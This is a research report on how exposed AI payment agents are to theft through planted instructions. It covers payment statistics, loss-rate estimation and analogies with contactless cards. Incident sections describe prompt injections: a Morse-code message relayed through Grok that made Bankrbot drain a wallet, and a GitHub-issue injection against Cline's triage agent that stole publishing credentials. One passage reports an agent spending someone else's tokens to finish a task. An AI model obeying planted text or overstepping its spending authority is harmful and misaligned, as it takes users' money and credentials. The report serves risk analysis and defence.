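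Forter's count does not separate orders that a shopper approved from orders that nobody checked. Forestell wrote in September that the vast majority of deployments still kept a person involved, although pilots of fully autonomous purchasing were "gaining momentum quickly". Purchases without approval are therefore probably a small part of an already small total.

### Payments that nobody approves

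The x402 protocol offers the best public data on unattended payments, because it has no approval step and its payments appear on public blockchains. Visa and the data company Artemis found that by 21 April 2026 x402 had carried about $15.0 million in 109.6 million transactions, excluding the wash trading (people paying themselves to inflate the numbers) and test activity they could identify.

Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its totals imply a mean of about 14 cents. Visa probably meant a typical payment rather than the mean. The blockchain-data company Bitquery reports a median of 0.6 cents on Base, and a few large payments could pull the mean well above that. For forecasting theft, the typical payment is a better guide to what an agent's budget might allow.

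Other counts of roughly the same market are much higher. OpenZeppelin (2026) cites a report by the trading firm Keyrock that agents settled over $73 million in 176 million transactions between May 2025 and April 2026. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* notes that two sources measured the same 30 days at $24 million and roughly $3 million. a16z crypto invests in cryptocurrency companies, so it had little reason to draw attention to the lower number.

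Someone can inflate the number of x402 payments at almost no cost by sending the same money between their own wallets millions of times, because the facilitator pays the blockchain's transaction fees. Ling and colleagues traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, over the 280 days to 23 June 2026. They classed 21% of the payments as fictitious because the money went back to the same wallet or never left a closed group of wallets. Another 64% moved between linked wallets. A company that manages wallets for its customers could produce this pattern honestly, but such payments still aren't evidence of independent buyers.

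The remaining 15% went to recipients with no visible link to the payer. By value, up to $20.3 million could have been real trade, but only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service the researchers could name.

Real trade over x402 may not involve agents, since ordinary scripts can use it too. Hodge started with $52.7 million in payments on three blockchains and removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left about half the money. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that half, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million over 16 months, seemed to come from agents, depending on how strict a test he used. Both tests require the amounts to vary, so they could miss an agent that repeatedly pays one service the same price.

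| Count | Total | Part that passes a stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues, Base, 280 days | $44.1 million | $188,000 to $20.3 million, possibly independent trade |
| Hodge, three blockchains, 16 months | $52.7 million | $150,000 to $1.9 million, apparently from agents |

Hodge puts agents' spending at about $5,000 to $11,000 a month during 2026. The number of agents making payments peaked mid-year and then fell. The total value of x402 payments dropped by 77% between November 2025 and May 2026, according to CryptoSlate. Hodge traces much of the activity in late 2025 to speculation on novelty cryptocurrencies, so that drop doesn't necessarily mean that people withdrew permissions from agents.

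These payments are also too small to be an obvious target. *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), a FintecDaily article about a report by the blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis, puts 87% of agents' payments on Base between $0.0001 and $0.10. A demand for $3 would be at least 30 times as large, and a modest limit on each payment would block it. An attacker might do better to sell a worthless service for two cents and persuade agents to call it thousands of times. Hodge points out that such payments would fall below most of the value thresholds payment companies use to spot suspicious activity.

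### How ChatGPT gained and lost a checkout

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let ChatGPT users ask for a product, confirm the delivery details and pay without leaving the app. Etsy, one of the first sellers to join, made millions of items available. Someone looking at that number could easily have expected purchases through AI to rise quickly.

OpenAI staff found that users researched products in ChatGPT but few bought them there, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026). Walmart shoppers were a third as likely to buy in ChatGPT as when they clicked through to Walmart's own site. Daniel Danker, who leads Walmart's AI work, thought customers were afraid of receiving five boxes from five separate orders. Sellers also disliked losing the chance to show customers other products, and they thought the 4% fee reported by Fortune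 (2026) was too high.

OpenAI removed the feature on 4 March 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. Three weeks later, OpenAI said it would let merchants use their own checkouts and focus on helping people find products itself.

OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout less than six months after launching it, which shows that agents' permissions can narrow as well as widen. But this permission was never very broad, because the buyer confirmed each purchase. OpenAI had commercial reasons for the withdrawal, and none of the companies involved blamed fraud. The episode is therefore better evidence about whether people want to shop this way than about how vendors would respond to a wave of thefts.

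Purchases inside chatbots continued after the withdrawal. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* reported that in the same month, Gap said it would let customers buy its clothes directly in Google's Gemini. By late November, ChatGPT was again placing 18% of agents' orders on Forter's network, through ACP. A forecaster who had set ChatGPT's exposure to zero in March would have needed to raise it within months.

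### Why coding agents got permission sooner

Programmers have been much quicker to let agents work unattended. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, experienced users allowed full automatic approval in more than 40% of sessions. That figure covers only sessions in which someone was already using an agent, so it can't be compared with agents' share of holiday orders. The equivalent for payments would be the share of agents' purchases that nobody approved, which Forestell's description suggests is low.

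One reason for the difference is that a programmer can usually grant the permission alone, or with an employer's consent. A payment also needs the cooperation of the agent's maker, the shop, the card network and the bank. Mistakes in code are also easier to undo than mistaken payments.

Automatic approval also saves a programmer more effort than a shopper. A coding agent may ask to run dozens of commands in an hour, and answering each request can defeat the purpose of having an agent. A shopper who buys one pair of headphones saves only a single fingerprint scan. Confirmation is therefore likely to last longer for occasional, expensive purchases than for frequent, small ones.

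Coding agents may soon be able to make payments too. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (June 2026) reported that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, could eventually buy computing and other services on its own within limits set by the user. OpenAI lists Codex among the products ChatGPT Wallet is meant for, and Dune describes a Visa tool that lets agents pay by card from the command line.

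Coding agents with payment cards should have their own exposure estimate. A coding agent reads documentation written by strangers, often works without supervision, and has good reasons to buy a software licence. The fake licence page was designed to exploit these characteristics. Even if few programmers gave their agents a card, each of those agents could be far more exposed than a shopping agent that asks before every purchase.

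### Shops, banks and the question of who pays

Some companies have already refused to deal with agents. According to Constantin, United Airlines said in November 2026 that it would block them from booking tickets, and Amazon prevents outside agents from buying on its site. Constantin also lists the brokerage Schwab and the bank JPMorgan among the companies blocking agents. By contrast, PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta's Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026) reported that Walmart opened its systems to Muse in November.

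Amazon does not object to automated buying as such. According to Forrester, Amazon's own assistant, Rufus, can buy a product automatically once the price falls to a level the customer has chosen. The customer doesn't approve the purchase when it happens, but has already chosen the product and the highest price, so a lure on another website could do little to redirect the agent. Unattended purchases of this kind should count for much less in a forecast than purchases by an agent that chooses its own sellers.

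Banks have been among the most cautious about AI shopping agents. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reported on 24 September that a coalition of global banks feared the agents could expose card details and develop faster than consumer protections. In October JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned customers about "rogue agents" and the risk that liability would pass to them.

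The legal position gives some reason for caution. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published in December 2026 by the British security think tank RUSI, describes a hypothetical very small business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that gives new bank details, and the agent sends the money to that account without the owner seeing the payment.

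The business might recover its money under British law, which requires banks to promptly refund payments that the customer did not authorise. But a customer can give consent in advance, so the bank could argue that the owner authorised the payment by telling the agent to settle invoices. The owner could reply that permission to pay known suppliers does not extend to whatever account a fraudster names. The rules don't make clear which of them is right.

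The other route covers "authorised push payment" fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. Since October 2024, payment companies have had to reimburse consumers, charities and very small businesses for it. But the definition refers to a fraudster who manipulates, deceives or persuades "a consumer", and in this case the fraudster deceived only software. RUSI concludes that such a payment could be covered by neither set of protections.

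Visa acknowledges that it isn't obvious whether the user, the company running the agent, the model's developer or the merchant should bear the loss when a malicious prompt redirects an agent's spending. OpenAI says Wallet purchases keep the card's usual protections for eligible disputes, such as those over defective items. The record of each approval could help a customer who never agreed to a charge, but it could also help the bank if the customer approved a fraudulent charge without reading it carefully.

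How regulators settle these questions will affect how quickly permissions spread. If banks have to refund customers whose agents obey lures, the banks will have a strong incentive to block agents or require confirmation. If customers bear the losses, banks can be less strict, but well-informed customers may hold back from granting permissions. The rules could also affect the detection rate, since people are more likely to report a small theft when they expect a refund.

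### Fast or slow

The main argument for a fast opening is that much is already in place. OpenAI has agreements with three card networks and a working wallet, and it has said it intends to let users set limits instead of approving each purchase. If 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users let an agent make one purchase a month without approval, agents would make 12 million such purchases a month, far more than either estimate of agents' orders on Forter's network over the five-day holiday period. Muse overtook every other agent on that network in about ten weeks.

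Forestell expects businesses to adopt payments by agents before consumers do, because businesses deal with known suppliers under existing contracts and process many repetitive invoices. But invoices can arrive by email, and fraudsters have already begun to plant instructions for agents in emails.

Some industry forecasts are ambitious. Oteh said agents could make 10% of purchases next year, which would require their share to rise 25-fold from Huxiu's estimate or about 600-fold from Manic's. EMARKETER's *Visa will power agentic card payments on ChatGPT* predicts that US sales through AI platforms will grow from over $20 billion in 2026 to $144 billion within three years. It describes these sales as a first step towards purchases by agents, so its prediction is not a forecast of exposure.

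One argument for a slow opening of payments to agents is that shoppers have little to gain from it. Huxiu argues that paying online is already easy and that people spend most of their time deciding what to buy. An assistant that recommends a laptop has done most of the useful work before checkout. The argument is weaker for travel, where a booking can involve several sites and many forms, and agents' average order on Forter's network was $509.

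Agents also make ordinary shopping mistakes. Visa asked 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, with 15 shopping trips each. Wahba reported that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or even a suitable suggestion. People who have received the wrong item will want to keep the confirmation screen, even if they have never heard of prompt injection.

Each case could be right about different permissions. Purchases that a shopper approves are already growing quickly and could keep growing without any change in the law. Unattended purchases from sellers that the agent chooses face more obstacles, and consumers have so far shown little demand for them. Coding agents and business invoices look like the most likely exceptions, because repeated approvals there take up a significant amount of the user's time.

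A change to Wallet's approval rule would be a particularly useful leading indicator. If OpenAI let users set a monthly limit instead of approving each purchase, the permission would become available to every eligible user at once. The share of users who set a limit would be more informative than any of the surveys, especially if OpenAI also disclosed how many of those users let their agents buy from unfamiliar sellers.

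## Loss records, and what an absence of losses shows

Some agents have already held valuable permissions long enough to cause losses. By early December 2026, at least two incidents were well documented: a theft from a cryptocurrency wallet and a theft of a software company's publishing credentials. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a hijacked agent paying a thief by card or bank transfer, although banks' complaint files or court papers could contain some.

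### Cryptocurrency agents

The wallet theft took place on the social network X on 4 May 2026. It involved Grok, xAI's chatbot, and Bankrbot, an agent that makes cryptocurrency transactions in response to posts. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, an X user reportedly asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code and relay it to Bankrbot. The decoded message was an instruction to send 3 billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet to another address, and Bankrbot sent them. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* put their value at $155,000 to $200,000.

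The cause is fairly clear, even though someone deleted the original post before CryptoSlate could examine it. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reported that Bankr, the company behind the agent, said a prompt injection had led Grok to issue the instruction. Grok's part is only a borderline case of indirect prompt injection, since the attacker wrote to Grok directly. Bankrbot's part is a clearer case, because it treated a stranger's text as an order from the wallet's owner.

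Nobody at xAI seems to have decided to give Grok the authority to make transfers. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with its service. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker then sent Grok's wallet a Bankr membership token, which enabled transfers, while CryptoSlate reports that the attacker found such a token already there. If BeInCrypto is right, the attacker supplied the missing permission, and a forecaster who had asked xAI which of its systems could spend money would probably have missed Grok.

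Bankr's developers had also left out a safeguard when they rewrote its agent. An earlier version ignored replies from Grok to prevent this kind of attack.

Bankr said that 80% of the funds came back, which would leave about $31,000 to $40,000 missing at the original prices. Loss totals can therefore differ fivefold depending on whether they subtract recovered funds. A group from the DRB community said the attacker offered to return the money only after its members had obtained the attacker's personal details.

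A later case is harder to classify. Yellow's *Bankr Halts Trading After 14 Wallets Lose $150K To AI Attack* reported that the founder of the security company SlowMist blamed misplaced trust between automated agents, and again pointed to Grok and Bankrbot. But Bankr warned victims that the attacker might have their seed phrases, the master passwords for their wallets, which would let a thief take the money without deceiving an agent. Until the cause is known, a forecaster could count this as a possible incident and check how much the forecast depends on it.

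Crowdfund Insider's *DeFi and Crypto Ecosystem Faces Considerable Threats from Supply Chain Vulnerabilities* (2026) called the May theft the first documented case of prompt injection draining a live wallet. Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* mentions what may be an earlier case, in which a bot belonging to an OpenAI developer sent away its entire $250,000 holding of a meme coin. It would count only if a stranger's message manipulated the bot, rather than the bot simply making a mistake.

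Irish Tech News' *The risks related to AI Agent Wallets* describes losses of roughly $600 million at two cryptocurrency projects, Kelp DAO and Drift Protocol, as "related failures". Counting these losses would multiply the recorded total by several thousand, so a forecaster should first look for evidence that an agent obeyed planted text. Thieves can also rob an agent's owner without planting text. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists*, a developer's review, concludes that the attacker who robbed the trading agent AIXBT had access to its control panel and did not need prompt injection.

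### Stolen developer secrets

Cline makes a coding agent that programmers can install from npm, a public library of software packages. The company used another agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the issues people filed on GitHub. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an unknown attacker reportedly used a prompt injection against the sorting agent, then tampered with files that Cline's automated jobs shared, and thereby obtained credentials for publishing Cline's software. On 17 February 2026 someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version that installed the agent OpenClaw on users' machines without asking them.

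*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* reports that the security researcher Adnan Khan warned Cline about the weakness on 1 January, and that the attacker came across Khan's demonstration before he was ready to publish it.

Cline lost control of its own release, so this was an incident even if little harm followed. Cline found no evidence that users' data had leaked and maintains that the release delivered no malicious code, but OSV's public advisory, *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), is titled "Malicious code in cline". A forecaster who counts only malicious releases could therefore either include or exclude this event.

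The number of victims is also uncertain. The Hacker News (2026) cites an estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads in eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats a blog headline that gives the figure as machines instead of downloads. One machine can download a package several times, and automated build systems routinely do. Microsoft's security team saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

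*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes a near miss from October 2026. The company Forever Security found a planted instruction file in a customer's downloads folder. The file told a coding agent to install a package known to be malicious. Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any code ran, and it could not work out how the file got there. Near misses like this help in estimating how often agents encounter malicious instructions and how often they follow them, but a count of losses should leave them out.

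Agents can also expose secrets or misuse money without reading planted instructions, so better defences against such instructions would not have prevented either of the following cases. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reported that Claude Code had saved credentials along with commands that users approved, and that researchers had found 2,539 of these credentials in public GitHub repositories. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an agent that spent someone else's test tokens, which had little real value, to finish a task.

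A much larger case falls just outside the definition of an incident. PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker* lists the takeover of up to 20,225 Instagram accounts through a flaw in Meta's account-recovery chatbot, which linked attackers' email addresses to accounts without checking who owned them. The case falls outside the definition because the attackers could ask the chatbot directly, without planting the request in something it would read for another user. It therefore belongs in a forecast of all harm from manipulated agents but not in one limited to lures.

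### Card and bank payments

RUSI used a hypothetical invoice to explain the risk to bank payments as recently as 2 December 2026. Official fraud statistics do not yet count cases in which criminals deceived an agent separately. RUSI cites a 370% increase in reports of AI-enabled fraud to Britain's national fraud-reporting service. But criminals can also use AI to invent identities or write convincing messages to people, so the increase does not show how often they deceived an agent.

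RUSI also describes a case that shows how hard attribution could be. After the shoe retailer Russell & Bromley's website closed, fraudsters set up copies of it, and in June 2026 a scam-checking service found that ChatGPT included some of them in its answers to shopping questions. A customer who paid one of these sites would probably report a fake shop and might never mention ChatGPT. There is no evidence that the fraudsters used planted instructions, and an ordinary fake site might have been enough.

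### The rule of three

With no confirmed payment losses, a forecaster can still estimate how high the loss rate might be. Suppose agents make N purchases, each with the same independent probability r of causing a loss through a lure. The chance of no losses is (1 − r)^N, which is very close to e^(−rN) when r is small. The highest rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing no losses satisfies

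e^(−rN) = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives rN = −ln 0.05, which is about 3, so

r ≈ 3/N

If a million purchases cause no losses, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the loss rate at about three per million. If the true rate were any higher, a million purchases would pass without a loss less than 5% of the time. This is not the same as a 95% chance that the true rate is below three per million.

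This calculation assumes that every loss is recorded. If only a fraction d of losses are detected, the recorded rate is rd, where r is the true rate, and the upper bound on r becomes 3/(dN). If one loss in 20 is detected, the upper bound for the same million purchases is 60 losses per million.

### Adding what is already known

The rule of three ignores any other evidence about the rate. A Bayesian estimate starts with a prior, a probability distribution that represents what the forecaster believed before looking at the loss records. The gamma distribution is convenient for this purpose. Its density is proportional to

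r^(a − 1) × e^(−br)

and its mean is a/b. A forecaster who chooses it is, roughly speaking, claiming to know as much as someone who has seen a losses in b purchases.

If the records then show k losses in N purchases, the probability of that result is proportional to r^k × e^(−rdN). Multiplying this by the prior gives another gamma distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + dN in place of b. The updated estimate is therefore

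(a + k)/(b + dN)

Suppose a forecaster starts with an estimate of 20 losses per million purchases, using a = 1 and b = 50,000. After a million purchases with no recorded loss, the estimate falls to just under one per million if every loss is detected, but only to 10 per million if 5% are. In the 5% case, a single recorded loss would bring the estimate back to 20 per million.

The estimate also depends on the prior. Setting a = 0.2 and b = 10,000 gives the same starting estimate but puts more weight on rates close to zero. With 5% detection and no recorded loss, the estimate then falls to about 3.3 per million instead of 10. Forecasters should report results under more than one prior when they have this little data.

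The detection rate is usually uncertain too, and using an average can be misleading. Suppose the loss rate is equally likely to be one or ten per million purchases, and the detection rate is equally likely to be 2% or 50%, independently of the loss rate. After a million purchases with no recorded loss, the probability of the higher loss rate falls from 50% to 34%. Using the average detection rate of 26% would wrongly put it at 9%. The lack of records is evidence of poor detection as well as few losses, and it raises the probability that the detection rate is 2% from 50% to 75%.

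### When no recorded losses means very little

An absence of recorded losses is informative only if a dangerous loss rate would probably have produced some. The table uses an assumed true rate of 100 losses per million purchases.

| Purchases | Detection rate | Expected recorded losses | Chance of recording none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5% | 0.05 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 1 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 5% | 0.5 | 61% |
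| 1,000,000 | 5% | 5 | 0.7% |

In the first row, a forecaster who thought this rate and a rate of zero equally likely should lower the probability of this rate only from 50% to 49% when no losses are recorded. In the last row, the same lack of records would be strong evidence against this rate.

The worked example in the model of incident rates implied one loss per ten million tasks. At that rate, even if every loss were detected, there would be a 90% chance of recording none in a million tasks. Ruling out such a rate with 95% confidence would take 30 million tasks without a recorded loss, or 600 million if only 5% of losses were detected.

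Estimates of the number of orders agents placed on Forter's network over the 2026 holiday weekend ranged from 16,000 to 400,000. Even if none of these orders led to a recorded loss, and only 5% of losses are detected, that would still be consistent with 150 losses per million orders on the higher estimate and 3,750 per million on the lower one. It is also too early to treat the orders as loss-free, because many cardholders won't have checked their statements by early December.

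Purchases should count towards N only if agents made them with the permission under study. Suppose shoppers approved 990,000 of a million purchases and agents made the other 10,000 unattended. With perfect detection and no losses, the upper bound for unattended purchases is 300 per million, a hundred times the bound for the full million. If a vendor then stopped requiring approval for any purchase, the earlier million would provide little evidence that the change was safe.

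The rule of three also assumes that purchases are independent, but purchases by agents that share a model are not. Suppose those million purchases exposed agents to only 20 different lures, and that each lure either worked on every agent or on none. The absence of losses would then be evidence from only 20 trials, and the next similar lure could still have as much as a 14% chance of fooling every agent that reads it.

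### Why losses go unrecorded

The detection rate can be very low even if no single step in recording a loss is especially unlikely to succeed. In a hypothetical case where victims notice 40% of losses, trace 25% of those to an agent and report 50% of the ones they trace, the detection rate is 5%.

Small sums make each step harder, and a bank may refund a $3 charge without asking how it happened. If the agent conceals the payment, even a careful user may not connect a charge that appears weeks later to the task.

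The two confirmed incidents were unusually easy to detect. Bankrbot announced its transfer on X, and the transaction appeared on a public ledger. In Cline's case, a company that monitors npm flagged the unauthorised release 14 minutes after it appeared. The company detected the use of the stolen credential rather than the theft, so a thief who had used a stolen credential only to read private files might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

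The recorded thefts are from cryptocurrency wallets and public software projects, and none are from bank cards. This is weak evidence that cards are safer. Cryptocurrency agents may suffer more losses because they were allowed to pay without approval earlier than card agents were, or their losses may be more visible to the public.

Incidents are also recorded late. If the AI Incident Database numbers its entries in the order it creates them, it added the Cline incident from February after the Bankr theft in May, a delay of at least 76 days. A count for the most recent quarter will therefore usually be too low, and a forecaster could mistake an incomplete quarter for a fall in losses.

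Comparing two incident databases gives an estimate of how many incidents are missing from both. If one database has 12 incidents, another has ten, and four appear in both, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 4, or 30. The first database would then have recorded 40% of them. This works only if appearing in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to appear in the other. Both databases may rely on the same news stories, which would increase the overlap and make the estimated total too low.

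A company could measure part of the detection rate more directly with a controlled test. With customers' consent, it could have their agents make small decoy purchases, count how many customers reported the charges, and refund the money later. Customers who knew about the test might pay closer attention than usual, so the result would probably be an upper limit.

### Demonstrations recorded as losses

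Databases can also contain losses that never happened. The OECD's AI incident monitor automatically collects and classifies news stories. Its AI-generated entry on the fake licence page describes "financial losses" and classifies the harm as realised. Zscaler had shown only payments in a sandbox.

Other entries contain similar errors. OECD's *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft* (2026) gives security researchers' demonstration of the attack as the reason for recording an incident, and names no victim. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) concerns flaws that another security company discovered in Microsoft and Salesforce products. The summary describes what attackers could do with the flaws, but the explanation below it treats the data theft as having already happened.

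The monitor also recorded a real loss, in OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), so its entries are useful leads as long as someone checks each one against the original report.

PointGuard AI's tracker would mislead anyone who used it as a record of losses. Its seven entries for May 2026 are all software flaws or demonstrated attacks, none of which involved a loss, and it omits the Bankr theft, the one loss that occurred that month.

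False entries don't reliably make up for missing ones. Suppose 40 incidents occur in a year, and a database records 10% of them but also records 12 demonstrations as losses. It will have 16 entries, which is four times the number of real incidents it contains but less than half the number that occurred. If researchers publish twice as many demonstrations the following year, the count will rise to 28 even if the number of incidents stays the same.

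### What reporting duties would improve

Companies now have considerable freedom over what they disclose and when. According to PointGuard AI's tracker, 84 days passed before the Australian government learned that an OpenAI agent had got into its Medicare statistics portal. Google disclosed a security-test incident from May only after press enquiries in September. A company whose agent obeyed a lure would have similar reasons to delay, though neither of these cases involved one.

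A legal duty to report could shorten these delays and increase the share of known losses that enter the records. Suppose that, in the example with a 5% detection rate, the duty led companies to trace 75% of noticed losses to an agent and report all of those. The detection rate would rise to 30%, and the upper bound on the loss rate after a million purchases with no recorded loss would fall from 60 per million to 10. But victims would still notice only 40% of losses, so reporting alone could not raise the detection rate above 40%.

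The duty to report losses would need to cover small ones. A threshold of $10,000 would exclude every purchase of a fake $3 licence, even if thousands of people bought one. Payment companies are better placed than individual victims to report such thefts, because they can see many small charges going to the same seller. They could report the charges as one total, with the number of customers affected.

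Payment companies often can't tell whether an agent made a purchase, and the agent's maker may not know that the customer later disputed it. An August 2026 article in Fortune proposes a shared task reference that would link the companies' records of the same job, much as engineers already trace an operation across several computer systems. To protect privacy, the reference would be short-lived and visible only to the companies involved. It would help investigators show that an agent made a disputed payment, but they would also need a copy of what the agent had read to show that it acted on a lure.

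Companies should also report their agents' exposure, with and without human approval, even in periods with no known losses. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a report of zero losses covers a hundred purchases or a hundred million. Reports of attempted payments that safeguards stopped would also be useful.

A duty to report only known losses could give companies an incentive not to investigate suspicious charges. Requiring companies to keep agents' logs for a fixed period, and allowing regulators to inspect a sample, would reduce that incentive.

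Forecasters would also have to account for how the duty changes the count. If the detection rate rose from 5% to 30%, recorded incidents would increase sixfold even if the true number stayed the same. Running the old and new counting methods side by side for a few months would help separate better reporting from a real increase in losses.

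## Earlier technologies in which harm waited for adoption

Payments and computers have gone through similar changes, so a forecaster can check how long crime took to follow a new permission and whether it grew in step with use. The main danger is selection bias, because crime waves are better documented than fears that came to nothing. The cases below therefore include one predicted crime wave that never arrived and another that came years later than security companies had warned.

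### Contactless cards in the United Kingdom

A contactless card lets its holder pay small sums without entering a PIN. Anyone who steals the card gets the same permission until the bank cancels it or a shop's terminal asks for the PIN. British banks introduced the cards in 2007. According to Barclays' *Value of contactless payments up nearly 50 per cent in 2022* (2023), the limit for one payment rose from £20 to £30 in 2015, to £45 in 2020 and to £100 on 15 October 2021.

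Many people feared that a thief with a card reader would take money from contactless cards in strangers' pockets. Computer Weekly's *UK Finance plays down fraud threat through contactless card skimming* reported in 2018 that UK Finance, the banks' trade body, had no verified case of contactless fraud on a card still in its owner's possession; the losses came from lost and stolen cards. Some owners may have overlooked a small charge, but banks had issued over 100 million of these cards by then, and if skimming had been common, at least a few cases would probably have been confirmed.

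| Period | Limit per payment | Contactless fraud | Contactless spending | Fraud per £100 spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | £20, then £30 | £2.8m | £7.75bn | 3.6p |
| 2016 | £30 | Almost £7m | £25.2bn | 2.7p |
| First half of 2018 | £30 | £8.4m | £31.9bn | 2.5p |
| First half of 2019 | £30 | – | – | 2.7p |
| First half of 2022 (probable date) | £100 | £15.4m | £117bn | 1.5p |
| 2024 | £100 | About £43m | – | 1.3p |
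| First half of 2025 | £100 | – | – | 1.2p |

The first two rows come from BBC News' *Contactless payment fraud soars to £7m* and the third from Infosecurity Magazine's *Contactless Fraud Losses Double but Remain Low*. The figures for 2019 and 2022 are from a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the HM Treasury*. The answer's own totals for 2022 give a rate of 1.3p rather than 1.5p. The latest rate is from Which?, and the rate for 2024 is from the FCA's *Proposed contactless changes could increase convenience for consumers* (2025). The 2024 total is calculated from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which puts contactless fraud at £46.8 million in 2025, up 8% on 2024.

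The money lost each year rose about sixfold between 2016 and 2024, while the loss on each £100 spent fell by half, so a headline that reported only one of these figures would be accurate but incomplete.

The rate fell partly because safeguards improved. Terminals used to approve many payments without contacting the card issuer, so a card could keep working after its owner cancelled it. Infosecurity Magazine reported that most contactless payments now go to the issuer for approval, which lets the issuer decline a cancelled card.

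Another part may come from phone payments, which the spending figures seem to include and which usually require a fingerprint, a face scan or a passcode. If the figures do include them, growth in phone payments would lower the average rate even if a stolen card were as useful to a thief as ever. The same could happen with agents if a company divided its losses by all purchases, including those that shoppers approved.

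The effect of the £100 limit is hard to isolate. Fraud in British shops, including fraud with a PIN, rose from £48.3 million in 2021 to £72.0 million in 2022 and £88.7 million in 2023. But shops were closed for part of 2021. Compared with 2019, the last year before the pandemic, fraud was 12% higher in 2022 and 38% higher in 2023. Prices and card use had also risen since 2019.

The record since 2021 gives little support to UK Finance's warning, in its response to the regulator, that an even higher limit might encourage card theft. Banks counted 449,189 cases of fraud on lost and stolen cards in 2025, slightly fewer than the 460,142 in 2019. The average loss per case rose from about £206 to £244, partly because of inflation. A second rule helps to explain why the average did not rise in proportion to the limit. Banks must ask for a PIN after either £300 of contactless spending or five payments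 in a row, so a thief can take at most £300 or £500 from a card, depending on the bank's rule.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) considered what might happen if banks raised the limit again, to £150. Its worst case assumed that thieves and banks would behave as they had in 2021, and fraud would then rise by up to £31.3 million a year, according to Payment Expert (2025). The article also calls this a 131% increase, but that percentage must have a different baseline from the 2024 total, since £31.3 million is about 72% of that total.

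The FCA eventually removed its limits. FCA's *Handbook Notice No 136* (2025) explains that from 19 March 2026 a bank may skip the PIN for any contactless payment it reasonably judges to be low-risk. Among members of the public who responded to the proposal, 84% opposed it. The FCA went ahead partly because banks, which must normally refund fraud victims, had said they would probably keep the £100 limit for the time being. UK Finance told customers that most would see no immediate change.

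So the legal permission widened in March while exposure probably stayed much the same. A forecaster should expect any rise in crime to follow a large bank raising its own limit, rather than the rule change, because few customers will adjust their limits themselves. The industry told the FCA that fewer than 1% of customers who can set a personal limit do so. If people are equally passive about agents' settings, a vendor's defaults will matter far more than the controls it offers.

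### Where thieves went instead

As contactless fraud grew in the United Kingdom, it probably replaced some other card fraud. In 2018 it made up just under 28% of face-to-face card fraud, according to the Atlanta Fed's *What can we learn about fraud from the United Kingdom* (2019), which implies about £19 million out of £69.8 million. By 2025 it had more than doubled, to £46.8 million out of £86.3 million. Face-to-face fraud as a whole rose by only 24%, because the other kinds fell from about £50 million to £40 million. Some thieves had probably switched from watching people type their PINs to tapping stolen cards.

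Fraud shifted in a similar way as bank customers moved from websites to apps. UK Finance recorded £5.7 million of fraud through mobile banking in 2016 and £43.9 million in 2025. Over the same years, fraud through banks' websites fell from £101.8 million to £52.6 million, and total losses across mobile, online and telephone banking fell by about a quarter. Someone who forecast the mobile figure perfectly but treated it as new harm would have wrongly expected total losses to rise.

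Safeguards also changed what thieves did. Banks began requiring one-time passcodes for many online card payments, and thieves responded by tricking customers into revealing them. Cases of fraud with stolen card details more than doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 3.2 million, but the average loss fell from £300 to £132, so total losses barely changed.

Bank transfer fraud is the closest parallel to the fake licence page. British banks now check whether the name on an account matches the one the customer typed, which helps against criminals who redirect a payment meant for someone else. These scams' share of losses from transfers that customers were tricked into making fell from over half in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. Losses from payments to people the victim meant to pay, such as dishonest sellers and promoters of fake investments, rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million. If payment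 companies give agents reliable checks on recipients, attackers may likewise switch from trying to change bank details to selling worthless things.

### Pix and the night-time limit

Brazil's central bank launched Pix in November 2020. It lets people send money from a phone within seconds at any hour, and transfers between individuals are generally free. Criminals soon began using it in "lightning kidnappings", in which they hold someone briefly and force the victim to hand over money. Earlier kidnappers had taken victims to cash machines, where withdrawal limits capped how much they could get. With Pix, they could make the victim send much of an account's balance on the spot.

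In October 2021 the central bank began capping transfers between individuals at 1,000 reais (then just under $200) from 8 p.m. to 6 a.m. The cap covered Pix and other kinds of transfer. Customers could ask for a higher limit, but their bank had to wait at least 24 hours before granting it, so kidnappers could not make a victim raise the limit and pay immediately.

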